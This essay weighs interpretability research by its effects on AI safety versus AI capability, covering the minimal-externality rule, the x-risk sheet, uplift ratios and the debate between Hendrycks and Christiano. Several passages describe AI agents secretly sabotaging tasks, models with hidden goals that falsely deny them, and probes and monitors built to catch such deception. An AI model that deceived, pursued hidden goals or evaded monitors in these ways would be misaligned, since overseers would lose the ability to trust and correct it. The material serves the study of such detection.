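# Judging interpretability research by its effects on AI safety and AI capability

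## What is being classified, and why

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted by an automatic training process. Its developers can read all of these numbers and still not know what they do. Interpretability researchers try to find out which internal patterns represent which concepts, and what steps a model takes to get from a question to an answer. They usually justify the work as a contribution to AI safety, because a fault is easier to catch if someone can see where it is. But the same understanding can help engineers build a stronger model, which anyone who regards strong models as dangerous will consider a harm. Researchers have proposed several tests for telling the two effects apart.

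A lie detector for language models is the kind of work that should pass such a test. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built one at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a statement that the speaker should know to be false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. They fed the transcripts to finished models, recorded the activations (the numbers that flow through a network's layers while it processes text), and trained small classifiers to recognize the lies from the activations alone, without changing the models' weights.

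The main trial used SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated jobs in which an AI agent does an ordinary task and, on the experimenters' instructions, also pursues a hidden one. The best classifier reached an AUROC of 98.7%, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen step from after the sabotage began higher than a randomly chosen innocent step. Guessing would give 50%. The best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions reached 97.7%. The gap widened when the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms. On one large model, their best classifier caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the post-sabotage steps than a language model that read the transcript.

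*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism in attention, the component that lets a language model look back at earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) while it predicts the next one. Units of attention called induction heads search the text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head favors B. The paper argues that these heads play a major part in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) also treats the mechanism as particularly important for that ability.

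Within months, another group used this discovery to design a new kind of layer. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) studied state space models, an alternative to attention. The computation these models need grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows with the square of the length, but they were worse at language. To find out why, the group tested small networks on a task modeled on what induction heads do. Attention scored 100%, and two existing state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8%, where guessing would score 5%. The group inferred that the older designs lacked the ability to remember the token that follows a particular event and the ability to compare tokens across a sequence. They built a layer called H3 that has both abilities, and it scored 100% on the task.

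The benefit carried over to ordinary text. A 125-million-parameter model that combined H3 with two layers of attention reached a perplexity of 19.6, against 20.6 for a standard Transformer (the usual attention-based design). Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Such hybrids also generated text 2.4 times faster than Transformers. These models were tiny by current standards, but it is unusually easy to trace how an interpretability finding led to a stronger and faster model.

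Most people would call the lie detector safety research and H3 capability research. The induction-head study falls between them and is harder to classify. The researchers' motives do not help much in classifying it. Olsson and colleagues worked at Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends interpretability on safety grounds. He argues that training may produce models that deceive people or seek power, and that nobody can detect deceptive reasoning in a model without seeing clearly how it works inside. A researcher can sincerely agree with him and still publish a finding that leads to a better architecture.

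### The main kinds of interpretability

The type of method may determine how a piece of research should be classified. Several types, called fixed-model methods, study a model without changing it. Probing, the technique behind the lie detector, trains a small classifier on a model's activations to tell whether some property is present. It depends on the model having a reasonably consistent internal sign of that property. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that looks up stored replies in a huge table, which would be much harder to probe for deception than a model with a "deception" feature that always fires when it lies. Circuit analysis, which includes the work on induction heads, traces which components of a network pass information to which others to produce a behavior. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks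 that re-express a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each feature stands for a single concept. Auditing searches a model for hidden goals or faults, using whatever tools the investigator has. Data attribution traces a behavior back to the training examples that did most to cause it.

Other methods act on the model. Steering strengthens or suppresses particular activations while the model runs, to shift its output in a chosen direction. Model editing rewrites selected weights, for instance to replace a stored fact. Training on internal signals uses the output of a probe or similar tool as a reward or penalty during training. Some researchers also design architectures whose workings a person can follow.

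None of these labels determines the effect of the work. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogs more than 200 papers by the techniques they use to locate a mechanism and then manipulate it. It groups the applications under three aims: better alignment (safety and bias reduction), better capability (reasoning and multilingual skill) and better efficiency (cheaper training). The survey supports all three. It argues that progress through scale alone is running into bottlenecks and that further gains should come from improving models "from the inside". This is a capability argument for interpretability, made by people who work on it. Each piece of work has to be judged by its effects, and describing them requires a few terms.

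### Capabilities, externalities and uplift

General capabilities are broad abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficiency, as opposed to skill in one narrow application. A program that only reads chest X-rays can improve a great deal without any change in general capabilities. Efficiency is included because a developer who can run a model for half the money can afford a bigger one. H3 therefore improves general capabilities in two ways, through its better predictions and its speed.

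A capability externality is a gain in general capabilities that is a side effect of work aimed at safety. The phrase goes back to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). If the study of induction heads was safety work, H3 is one of its externalities. Such a gain is not necessarily harmful. *Safety and General Capabilities*, from the textbook AI Safety Book, gives the example of a more capable language model that is better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers but may also be better at deceiving people because it reasons better.

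Uplift is the change in safety or in capability that a piece of research causes, compared with what would have happened without it. In symbols, if S is the level of safety and C the level of general capability at some later date, then

ΔS = S(with the research) − S(without it)

ΔC = C(with the research) − C(without it)

The terms "without it" are hard to estimate, because nobody observes the world in which the research did not happen. Fu and colleagues also tested their networks on associative recall, a task they credit to a different source, in which the model must remember several pairs of items and return the partner of one item. This task exposed some of the same weakness in state space models, though less clearly (86% and 78%, against 100% for attention), so they might have arrived at something like H3 without the induction-head study. The uplift from the study is only the difference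 between the design they would have reached without it and the real one, or the time it saved.

Sometimes the causal link is even weaker. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) added a small gate to the output of attention and found that it removed attention sinks, a pattern described by earlier researchers in which attention concentrates on particular tokens that carry little information. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long texts, compared with 31.7 for the ungated one. The gain in capability is large, but it is unclear how much of it to credit to the people who first described the sinks, since an engineer trying out gates could have found this one without any theory of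 sinks.

Safety results need the same care. In one experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues took eight models that had acquired a secret goal in training and asked each whether it had a particular goal. Their probe separated false denials from true ones with a median AUROC of 90.8%. A much simpler method, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities it assigns to admitting and denying, scored 91.3%. The probe did much better than guessing but provided almost no uplift over the simpler method. On the sabotage tasks, the best probe did provide uplift, beating the simple method at a 1% false-alarm rate.

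The "without it" term is also easy to misjudge because many safety measures improve as models become more capable, even if nobody works on safety. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained simple probes to detect deceptive answers. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but were right 70 to 80% of the time on models above 7 billion, and more than 90% of the time on the versions trained for reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues saw a similar pattern with more elaborate probes, all of which did far worse on the smallest model of each family. A company could therefore report a sharp rise in lie-detection accuracy just by training a bigger model. Measuring what a new probe contributes requires comparing detectors on the same model, as the comparison with text monitors did.

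### Why the order of arrival matters

Concern about capability externalities rests on an older argument about technology in general. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to prevent. Bans get violated, and with some inventions, such as self-replicating nanomachines, a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. Vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons, and defenses against nanomachines should come before many independent powers can attack with them. On this view, a development that helps attack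 and defense equally is roughly neutral for security.

People who fear advanced AI care less about the total amount of safety research ever done than about how much is done before capability reaches a dangerous level. A reliable lie detector, for example, is most useful if it exists before the first model able to deceive its developers on something that matters, and much less useful five years afterward. Suppose, for illustration, that adequate safety methods are ten years away and dangerous systems twelve. A discovery that brings the safety methods one year closer and the dangerous systems three years closer would eliminate the two-year margin, even though it sped up safety research.

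Differential progress here means progress that moves safety ahead relative to capability, beyond the default trend. The principle does not by itself show that capability is dangerous. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He wrote that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other threats, including nanotechnology. Someone who still holds that view has little reason to count a capability externality as a harm. The tests for interpretability research rest on the opposite judgment, or at least on the more cautious one that extra capability has mixed effects and already has plenty of people working on it.

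### Three different questions

Discussions of whether some piece of interpretability is "really" safety work often run three questions together.

One criterion is whether the work raised general capabilities. The minimal-externality rule is based only on this criterion. Under it, researchers should keep ΔC, the change in general capabilities, as low as possible, ideally at zero, however large the gain in safety might be.

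Another question is whether the work raised safety by more than it raised capability. Answering it requires the uplift ratio, ΔS divided by ΔC. A researcher using this ratio can accept some capability gain if the safety gain is large enough.

The remaining question is whether the safety measure shows anything beyond capability. Researchers test this by scoring many models on a safety benchmark and on general capability, then calculating how closely the two rankings agree. This agreement is called the capabilities correlation. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed this check in *Safetywashing* because a benchmark that merely tracks capability lets a developer present an ordinary capability improvement as a safety advance. They add that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good; one that measured nothing would also have a low correlation.

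The minimal-externality rule and the safety-to-capability ratio can lead to different judgments of the same work. If safety and capability could be measured on comparable scales, a training method that raised safety by ten points and capability by one would break the rule but have a favorable ratio of ten. A study that had no effect on either would satisfy the rule, but its ratio would be undefined because it would be zero divided by zero.

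The lie detector does well under the rule, at least in its direct effects, because it doesn't make the models it is used on more capable. But if someone turned it into a benchmark that ranked models by how reliably a probe catches their lies, larger models would tend to score higher, and the benchmark might well fail the correlation test. Both verdicts would be correct, since the first is about the detector and the second is about using its score to compare models. The induction-head study is difficult to judge for a different reason. H3 counts against it under the rule, and it has no safety score to use in a correlation test. Its ratio depends on how much knowing about induction heads has helped later safety researchers, and that effect is spread over years of other people's work.

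## The rule that safety research should not raise general capabilities

Making a model more intelligent does not by itself make it safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare this to the difference between intellectual and moral virtues in people, who can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. If extra intelligence has mixed effects on risk, so does a safety project that also makes models more intelligent, and it will be hard to show that the project has reduced the total risk.

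Hendrycks and Mazeika respond with a recommendation that comes in three strengths. The mildest is that researchers should measure and publish their method's effects on both a safety metric and some correlate of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test) or scores in Atari games. A more demanding version is that the work should improve the balance between safety and capability, which the paper also loosely calls a safety-capabilities ratio. The strictest version, the minimal-externality rule, is that researchers who want to be even more cautious should avoid raising general capabilities at all.

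Even the strict version of the rule does not depend on capability being bad. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that humanity will eventually need more capable AI to reach its full potential, and they want people to stop thinking in terms of "safety vs. capabilities". They have in mind a division of labor in which safety researchers concentrate on improvements that would not happen by default.

### Models A, B and C

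The paper illustrates the idea with a diagram that plots a safety metric against general capabilities. Model A is the starting point. Model B is safer than A and equally capable, while model C is both safer and more capable. Suppose A scores 60 on safety and 50 on capability, B scores 70 and 50, and C scores 70 and 60. On the safety metric alone, B and C are equally good. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer B because C's additional capability could do harm that the metric does not measure. They also deny that C improves the balance.

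A chart of real image classifiers illustrates the notion of balance by comparing their accuracy with their skill at anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies, so a technique that raises accuracy moves a classifier along this trend and leaves it no safer than expected for its accuracy. Some anomaly-detection methods raise a classifier above the trend with little change in accuracy.

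No model in the diagram distinguishes the balance version of the rule from the strict one. Suppose a model D scores 75 on safety and 52 on capability, where the trend predicts a safety score of 62. D improves the balance because its safety gain is far larger than its small capability gain explains, but it breaks the strict rule because its capability still rose. Hardly anyone objects to research that produces a model like B, so the disagreement over the rule is mostly about research that produces models like D.

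### The x-risk sheet

To help researchers apply these ideas, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote the x-risk sheet, a 15-item questionnaire for them to attach to their papers. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) Questions 1 to 8 concern the work's long-term influence on advanced AI, and question 15 leaves room for comments. Questions 9 to 14 cover the balance between safety and capability.

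Question 9 is how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. The simplest good answer, according to the instructions, is that it improves safety and has no appreciable capability externalities. In question 10 the authors have to argue against themselves and name a way in which their work could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer. The other four questions have boxes to tick, and a tick counts against the work, though no single answer is decisive:

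- Question 11 is whether the work advances a task that capability researchers already study.
- Question 12 is whether it improves, or makes it easier to research, anything on a long list of general capabilities.
- Question 13 is whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in humans. If it does, the skill may be hard to separate from intelligence in machines as well.
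- Question 14 is whether the safety gain arrives along with, or because of, progress in other capabilities or in "the study of AI".

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for several existing papers, including *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the source of a widely used form of adversarial training. An adversarial attack makes the small change to an input that is most likely to fool the network. Adversarial training makes the network harder to fool by training it on such inputs. For question 9, they answered that the method fixes a real security weakness but lowers accuracy on ordinary images and requires considerably more computation for training. For question 10, they noted that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. They still left all four boxes blank because they considered this improvement a one-off with limited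 potential, and it was not part of the paper under review.

The low accuracy and high cost that help the paper on question 9 count against it on question 8, which is about whether an approach trades off strongly against capability or economic value. Hendrycks and Mazeika ticked the box for question 8 and observed that, because of this tradeoff, most image classifiers in real use are built without adversarial training. A safety method that makes models worse does not break the minimal-externality rule, but companies may not adopt it.

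Their reason for leaving the boxes blank matters more for interpretability. The sheet can be read in two ways. If authors answer only for what is in their own paper, the boxes for the study of induction heads can stay blank, because other people built H3. But question 12 also covers work that "facilitates" capability research, and it is hard to see how the study could avoid a tick under that wording.

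### A deception probe on the same form

The sheet is harder to fill in for a typical piece of interpretability research. Suppose a team trains a probe on the activations of a trained language model to detect deceptive answers. At the same rate of false alarms, the probe catches more lies than a monitor that reads only the text. The team publishes its code, its data, and an account of how the model represents the difference between true and false statements.

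| Question | Answer for the invented probe | Is the answer clear? |
|---|---|---|
| 9. More safety than capability? | Yes: it catches lies that the text monitor misses and does not change the model | Yes |
| 10. How could it do harm? | A developer might trust it too much and release a dangerous model | Yes, but not how likely this is |
| 11. An existing capability task? | No for lies, perhaps for honest mistakes | No |
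| 12. Help with general capabilities? | None from the detector itself, perhaps some from the published account | No |
| 13. Linked to general ability in humans? | No known link, so the box stays blank | No |
| 14. Safety through capability or the study of AI? | Depends on how literally one takes "the study of AI" | No |

The closest completed example is the sheet for *Neural Cleanse*, a method for finding trojans, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker has planted in a network. Hendrycks and Mazeika judged the method too specific to trojans to help with general capabilities. Under question 10, they warned that reliable detection might make armies more willing to trust AI and therefore to weaponize it, though they suspected that armies would have strong incentives to do so anyway. A lie detector raises a similar worry about misplaced trust.

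The answer to question 11 is unclear because a probe trained to recognize deliberate lies may also react to the model's honest mistakes. Reducing such mistakes is a normal aim of capability research. The team could check by testing the probe on them, and the result would also help considerably with question 12. But the published account of how the model represents truth would remain a problem, because nobody can predict whether an engineer will find a use for it.

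The comparison with humans in question 13 does not help much, because we can infer little about a classifier that reads activations from whether clever people are better at spotting lies. The worry behind the question does apply to probes, since those of Boxo and colleagues worked well only on larger models. But the question as written concerns human aptitude, so a team could leave the box blank in good faith.

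Taken literally, Question 14 would count against nearly all interpretability research, which exists to advance the study of AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika cannot have meant this, because they left the box blank for *Neural Cleanse* and their explanation of the question is only about high capability externalities. The probe passes if the question is read that way.

### What counts as a general capability

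The broad list in question 12 includes prediction, classification, estimating the state of the world, generating content, compressing data, reasoning, planning, doing research, optimization and making sequences of decisions. It also includes improvements to the learning process and to its efficiency and scalability. Three entries (following clear instructions, helpfulness and informativeness) describe what users want from an assistant. The others are recursive self-improvement (an AI making itself better), open-ended goals and access to the internet. The list ends with "or similar capabilities", so it is not meant to be complete.

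Efficiency is a difficult entry because almost any experimental project involves some engineering to make things faster. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, which introduced a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally, modified a popular software library to generate text faster so that the experiments would finish in a reasonable time. In their sheet for the paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika admitted under question 10 that this contributes to general capabilities research, but they left the box for question 12 blank because the change was a minor part of the work and other tools already gave similar speedups.

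That verdict is sensible, and it shows that the rule is less absolute in practice than it sounds. Its authors tolerate a small capability gain, and they judge its size by comparison with what would have happened without the work. An interpretability team that writes faster code for extracting activations could make the same defense. That defense would not work for H3, whose speed was one of the main results.

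The rule is harder to apply to helpfulness. Many safety researchers train models on human ratings of their answers, hoping to make the models do what people want. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that people prefer smarter models, so ratings of summaries, answers and code reward general ability even if researchers call the ratings "human values". Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend modeling values that depend less on the task, such as knowledge, friendship and other things that people consider good in themselves. A model could learn to give these more weight without getting better at writing code. How the rule applies to a model that refuses reasonable requests is less clear. Training it to comply makes it more helpful, which is on their list of general capabilities, but may not make it more intelligent.

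Truthfulness is also ambiguous. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (expressing the right amount of confidence in them) and honesty (reporting them as they are). Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and claims to be 95% sure of every answer. Training it to say "60%" would improve its calibration, although it would still get 40 questions wrong. Training it to stop denying things it internally represents as true would make it more honest, again without teaching it anything new. Raising its score to 80 would make it more accurate, which is plainly an advance in general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

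The division helps researchers choose a goal, but work aimed at safety can still raise capabilities. If a model's internal signal of truth is more reliable than its answers, a developer can use an honesty probe to choose the best of several answers, which makes the whole system more accurate. A well-calibrated agent can also plan better because it can better predict when its work needs checking. To find out whether a method raises capabilities, researchers have to measure accuracy with and without it.

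### The case for a strict rule

In a comment on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the strict rule accepted that the underlying goal is a better ratio of safety to capability. The defender still argued that researchers should choose projects by trying to minimize capability externalities, rather than by estimating both effects for each project and approving those with a good balance.

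The argument relies on a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which determines which choice is best, and a decision procedure, which is the method people should use to choose. The two can differ if people are bad at applying the criterion. For example, a hospital wants its doctors to prescribe whatever is best for the patient. But it may ban all gifts from drug companies, because doctors who had to judge whether a particular gift would affect their prescriptions would be likely to misjudge it in their own favor.

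The defender believed that AI researchers are in a similar position. The effects of their work are very uncertain. There is a great deal of money in making models more capable, companies are competing to do it, and people are good at finding reasons for what they already want to do. A project's safety benefit is often years away and easy to exaggerate, while a capability gain brings recognition or revenue almost immediately. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the extreme case of a team that considers its own motives the purest and concludes that it must build powerful AI first. They doubt that such a team could keep its lead, or that racing would reduce risk more than putting the same resources into safety.

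A strict rule is also easier to enforce across many people. A supervisor can check whether a method raised a model's accuracy, but has no comparable way to check a researcher's belief that the method will prevent a disaster in ten years.

This argument works only if people's judgment is bad enough. Suppose ten projects would each raise capability a little, and on balance six would do one unit of good each and four would do two units of harm each. A perfect judge would approve only the six good projects, producing six units of good. Researchers who talk themselves into approving all ten would do two units of net harm, so a rule that blocks every project would be better than their judgment. But if each bad project did only one unit of harm, approving all ten would do two units of net good, and the rule would be worse than even this very poor judgment.

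The defender's main evidence of poor judgment was InstructGPT, a language model that an alignment team at OpenAI trained to follow instructions by using human ratings. The defender believed it made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into the field. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who did early work on training from human feedback, instead attributed the excitement to OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT free and open to the public. Anthropic had trained a very similar system much earlier and used it for research while attracting almost no attention. If Christiano is right, a company can do such research without setting off a race, and critics should object to the publicity. But researchers often can't control what their employer does with the methods they develop.

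### The case for weighing each project

In the same thread, Christiano objected more broadly that the rule treats a question about consequences as a moral prohibition. Some ethical theories forbid certain acts, such as breaking a promise, even when the act would do more good than harm. He saw little reason to treat a small increase in capability this way, and he wanted supporters of the rule to produce at least a rough calculation. He guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored their work's effect on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He expected the same number of extra people working directly on capabilities to speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and much of the progress depends on computing power.

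The objection is strongest against an outright ban. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend only that safety researchers "aim to avoid" externalities, and their treatment of the Jiminy Cricket software shows that they allow exceptions for small effects. Still, a project like model D, with a real capability gain and a much larger safety gain, would be a poor choice under their strict advice but a good one under Christiano's reasoning.

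He also found the word "capabilities" too vague. He wrote in the thread that people in the safety community often seemed to use it for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. By that standard, any work that makes AI systems more reliable in practice has large externalities. So does honesty research, since companies hesitate to release a product that confidently states falsehoods. The rule's defender replied that a product can become more valuable without the model inside it becoming more intelligent, and pointed to the list of general capabilities. This partly answers the complaint, because a model that becomes more honest without becoming more accurate does not improve at most of the listed capabilities. But the list also includes "helpfulness" and "informativeness", which are close to descriptions of what customers will pay for.

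Christiano made his most detailed argument about downsides in reply to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture. The post is mainly about people who deliberately advance capabilities because they expect this to help with alignment. Conjecture thought that anyone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe should find it obviously bad to speed up public progress toward human-level AI. The company accepted that circumstances might sometimes require doing so, but wanted much stronger evidence than people usually offer.

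Christiano agreed that researchers should prefer topics that speed up capabilities less, all else being equal, but he did not think this should weigh heavily in the choice of a safety project. He assumed that safety researchers make up 1 to 10% of the field, that they advance capabilities about a tenth as much as they would if they tried to, and that a month of faster capability progress does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety progress does good. Multiplying these figures gives a harm from faster capability progress equal to 1 to 10% of the value of the safety work. After further corrections, such as for the part of AI progress that comes from better hardware rather than research, he estimated the harm at about 1% of that value.

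He compared this small harm with what safety research would lose by avoiding it. If safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, he argued, the loss would be much larger than a 30% cut in safety output, because returns diminish as more people crowd into the remaining topics. He guessed that it would be at least two to four times worse than scaling down work on every topic.

A simple model suggests that crowding alone would not cause so large a loss. Suppose there are ten equally useful topics with ten researchers each, and that a topic's output grows with the square root of its number of researchers. Total output is then 10 × √10, or about 31.6. If the field drops three topics and moves their thirty researchers to the other seven, output falls to 26.5, a loss of 16%. If those thirty people leave safety research altogether, the loss is 30%, nearly twice the loss from spreading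 the same staff cut evenly over all ten topics. The loss could exceed 30% only if the excluded topics were more useful than average or the others depended on them. Both are plausible. For example, a technique for removing deceptive behavior is of little use to someone who cannot detect the behavior.

The two sides also disagree about how many topics the rule excludes. The rule's defender listed several areas that they thought improve safety with no general capability externalities, including trojans, anomaly detection and transparency, which covers interpretability. If that is correct, few researchers would have to change topic. Christiano thought interpretability's externalities were often well above zero, especially for work that reveals what a model is really doing. He said he and his critics differed most over the assumption that safety researchers contribute only a tenth as much to capabilities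 as capability researchers do. If safety research advanced capabilities as fast as capability research does, he said, the issue would deserve attention, and if safety research advanced them ten times as fast, the issue would be a major consideration in choosing projects.

### Problems that seem to need stronger models

Some safety researchers object to the rule because certain problems may be impossible to study until models can reason better. For example, a model too weak to keep track of what its listener knows cannot deceive in any sophisticated way, so a lie detector would have little to find. On this view, researchers who refuse to advance capabilities also give up studying the most important dangers.

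Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that safety researchers have enough to work on, because many important safety problems are neglected and can be studied with existing models. Advancing general capabilities is not neglected, so safety researchers can let the rest of the field build stronger models and then use those models for their own research.

The history of deception probes fits this answer fairly well. Boxo and colleagues did not have to build the larger models that their probes needed, because such models already existed. Christiano rejected the general rule, but he thought that safety researchers should not scale up models faster in order to study safety problems sooner. Much of the apparent value of doing so comes from being first to make easy discoveries, which someone can make later, when stronger models are available anyway. He contrasted this with avoiding every topic that has externalities,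 which would leave the easy discoveries in many areas permanently unmade.

However, waiting works only if safety researchers get access to the stronger models, including their activations, and if there is enough time between the first model that shows a problem and the first that is dangerous because of it. If the gap is a few months, a team that has waited may not have time to develop a remedy. That possibility is a much stronger reason to prepare experiments and tools on current models than to build the stronger model sooner, which would also bring the dangerous one closer.

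## Ratios of safety gain to capability gain

Anyone who is willing to accept a project like model D, which raises capability a little and safety much more, has to decide how large a safety gain is enough. The uplift ratio is the simplest arithmetic for this:

R = ΔS / ΔC

Model D raised safety from 60 to 75 and capability from 50 to 52, so its ratio is 15/2, or 7.5. Whether 7.5 is good depends on how much harm a unit of capability does. The exchange rate, λ, expresses this as the number of units of safety uplift needed to offset one unit of capability uplift. With it, we can calculate a project's net value:

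N = ΔS − λΔC

Model D has a net value N of 15 − 10 = 5 at an exchange rate λ of 5, but 15 − 20 = −5 at an exchange rate of 10. If the capability gain ΔC is positive, dividing N by ΔC shows that N is positive exactly when the ratio R is greater than λ, so the two measures always agree on whether such a project does more good than harm. This assumes that safety and capability have a common unit and that someone has estimated λ. Finding the unit and estimating λ are both hard problems.

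*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines the similarly named "harmful capability uplift ratio" as people's performance with AI assistance divided by their performance alone. A value of 5 means that people do five times as well at the task with assistance. This ratio describes how dangerous a model is and has no term for safety research.

### Ranking two projects

The ratio and the net value can rank two projects differently. Suppose project X is a discovery about how models reason that helps many safety teams and also some engineers, and project Y is a small refinement of a lie detector. Y could have the higher ratio even if X has the higher net value.

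| Project | ΔS | ΔC | R | N at λ = 2 | N at λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Y | 1 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Y has twice the ratio of X, whatever the exchange rate. But at λ = 2, X has almost nine times the net value of Y, because X is a much bigger project and the ratio doesn't measure size. X has the higher net value until λ reaches about 9.5. At λ = 12, the capability gain from X outweighs its safety gain, and only Y is worth doing. Two funders who agree on every fact about these projects could still choose differently if one is more worried about capability.

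### When capability stays level or falls

Many interpretability projects have little or no direct effect on capability, and the ratio works worst for these. If a lie detector leaves the model unchanged and nobody learns anything else from it, ΔC is zero and R is undefined, but the net value is ΔS.

Very small capability gains are nearly as troublesome, because nobody can measure them precisely. Suppose a project raises safety by 5 and seems to raise capability by 0.1, but the true capability gain could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. The ratio is 50 if the gain is 0.1, 17 if it is 0.3, 500 if it is 0.01, and −50 if it is −0.1. A very high ratio may therefore show little more than that the capability gain was small. The net value at λ = 2 varies only from 4.4 to 5.2 over the same range.

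Ratios can also mislead when one of the gains is negative. A project that raises safety by 1 and lowers capability by 0.5 has a ratio of −2. Adversarial training, which lowers accuracy, fits this pattern. A project that lowers safety by 1 and raises capability by 0.5 has the same ratio, although it is bad on both counts. Net value, the safety gain minus λ times the capability gain, ranks the two correctly. At λ = 2, it is 2 for the first project and −2 for the second.

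The net measure also has a weakness here, because half of the first project's net value comes from making the model worse. That benefit is doubtful if developers respond by not using the method, as with adversarial training. In such cases, publishing ΔS and ΔC separately is more informative than combining them in any way.

### One project and the overall balance

A project's own ratio is different from the overall balance, S/C, which compares the total level of safety with the total level of capability. The relation between them is like that between an exam result and a student's average. If ΔC is positive, a project raises the overall balance when its own ratio is higher than the existing one:

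(S + ΔS)/(C + ΔC) > S/C exactly when ΔS/ΔC > S/C

Model A scores 60 for safety and 50 for capability, a balance of 1.2. Model C adds ten points to each, so its ratio of safety gain to capability gain is 1 and the balance falls to 70/60, or 1.17. This fits Hendrycks and Mazeika's judgment that C does not improve the balance. Model D raises the balance to 75/52, or 1.44.

However, the overall balance depends on where each scale starts. Suppose a model could get 40 points on the safety test by guessing, and the testers decide to subtract them. A then has 20 points for safety and C has 30, so going from A to C raises the balance from 0.4 to 0.5. The verdict on C has changed even though the models are the same. R and N don't have this problem because they only use differences.

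A project can also improve the balance and still raise risk. Suppose a project starts from model A and adds 3 to safety and 2 to capability. Its ratio is 1.5, so it improves the balance slightly. At an exchange rate of 2, its net value is 3 − 4 = −1, so it leaves the world worse off.

The economist Li Gan has built a model in which this happens on a large scale. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a laboratory that goes from AI able to automate all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task. The hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, is

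[h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] × e^(−S)

Here F is the level of capability and Ḟ is the rate at which it rises. h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, measured so that adding about 0.69 (ln 2) halves the hazard.

Gan's figures are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not on measurements. Reaching the final model at full speed takes 18 months. Safety research during that time reduces that model's hazard almost fivefold, from 5.6 to 1.20 a month. But the hazard still rises about 250-fold from its starting level of 0.0047 a month, because the danger in the brackets grows much faster than the laboratory's safety knowledge. If the hazard stayed at its final rate, the chance of catastrophe within one month would be about 70%.

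### Height above the default trend

A safety gain can also be compared with the gain that usually comes with greater capability. If a safety score usually rises by β points for each extra point of capability, a project that raises safety by ΔS and capability by ΔC is ΔS − βΔC points above that trend. In the example of models A to D, β is 1, so B is 10 points above the trend, C is on it, and D is 13 points above it.

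The formula looks like the one for net value, but β is an empirical slope that anyone can estimate by plotting a set of models' scores on a test, while the exchange rate λ is a judgment about harm. At λ = 8, model D has a net value of 15 − 16 = −1, even though it is far above the trend. So a project can improve safety much more than the trend predicts from its capability gain and still have a negative net value.

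Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend improving a ratio, but their chart of image classifiers shows height above a trend, and they do not distinguish the two. Height above the trend helps show whether a safety gain is more than a side effect of a smarter model. Deciding whether to do the project still requires λ.

### What is scarce

The right measure depends on which resource will run out first. Suppose a funder will tolerate a total capability gain of one unit from all its projects. Project X would reach that limit and produce ten units of safety. Twenty projects like Y would reach the same limit and produce twenty units. When tolerated capability gain is the scarce resource, the funder should support projects in order of their ratios, highest first, until it reaches the limit.

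This procedure needs a good supply of small projects. If only three projects like Y exist, the funder will approve them first, using 0.15 of the budget and leaving too little for X. The funder then gets three units of safety instead of the ten that X alone would have produced.

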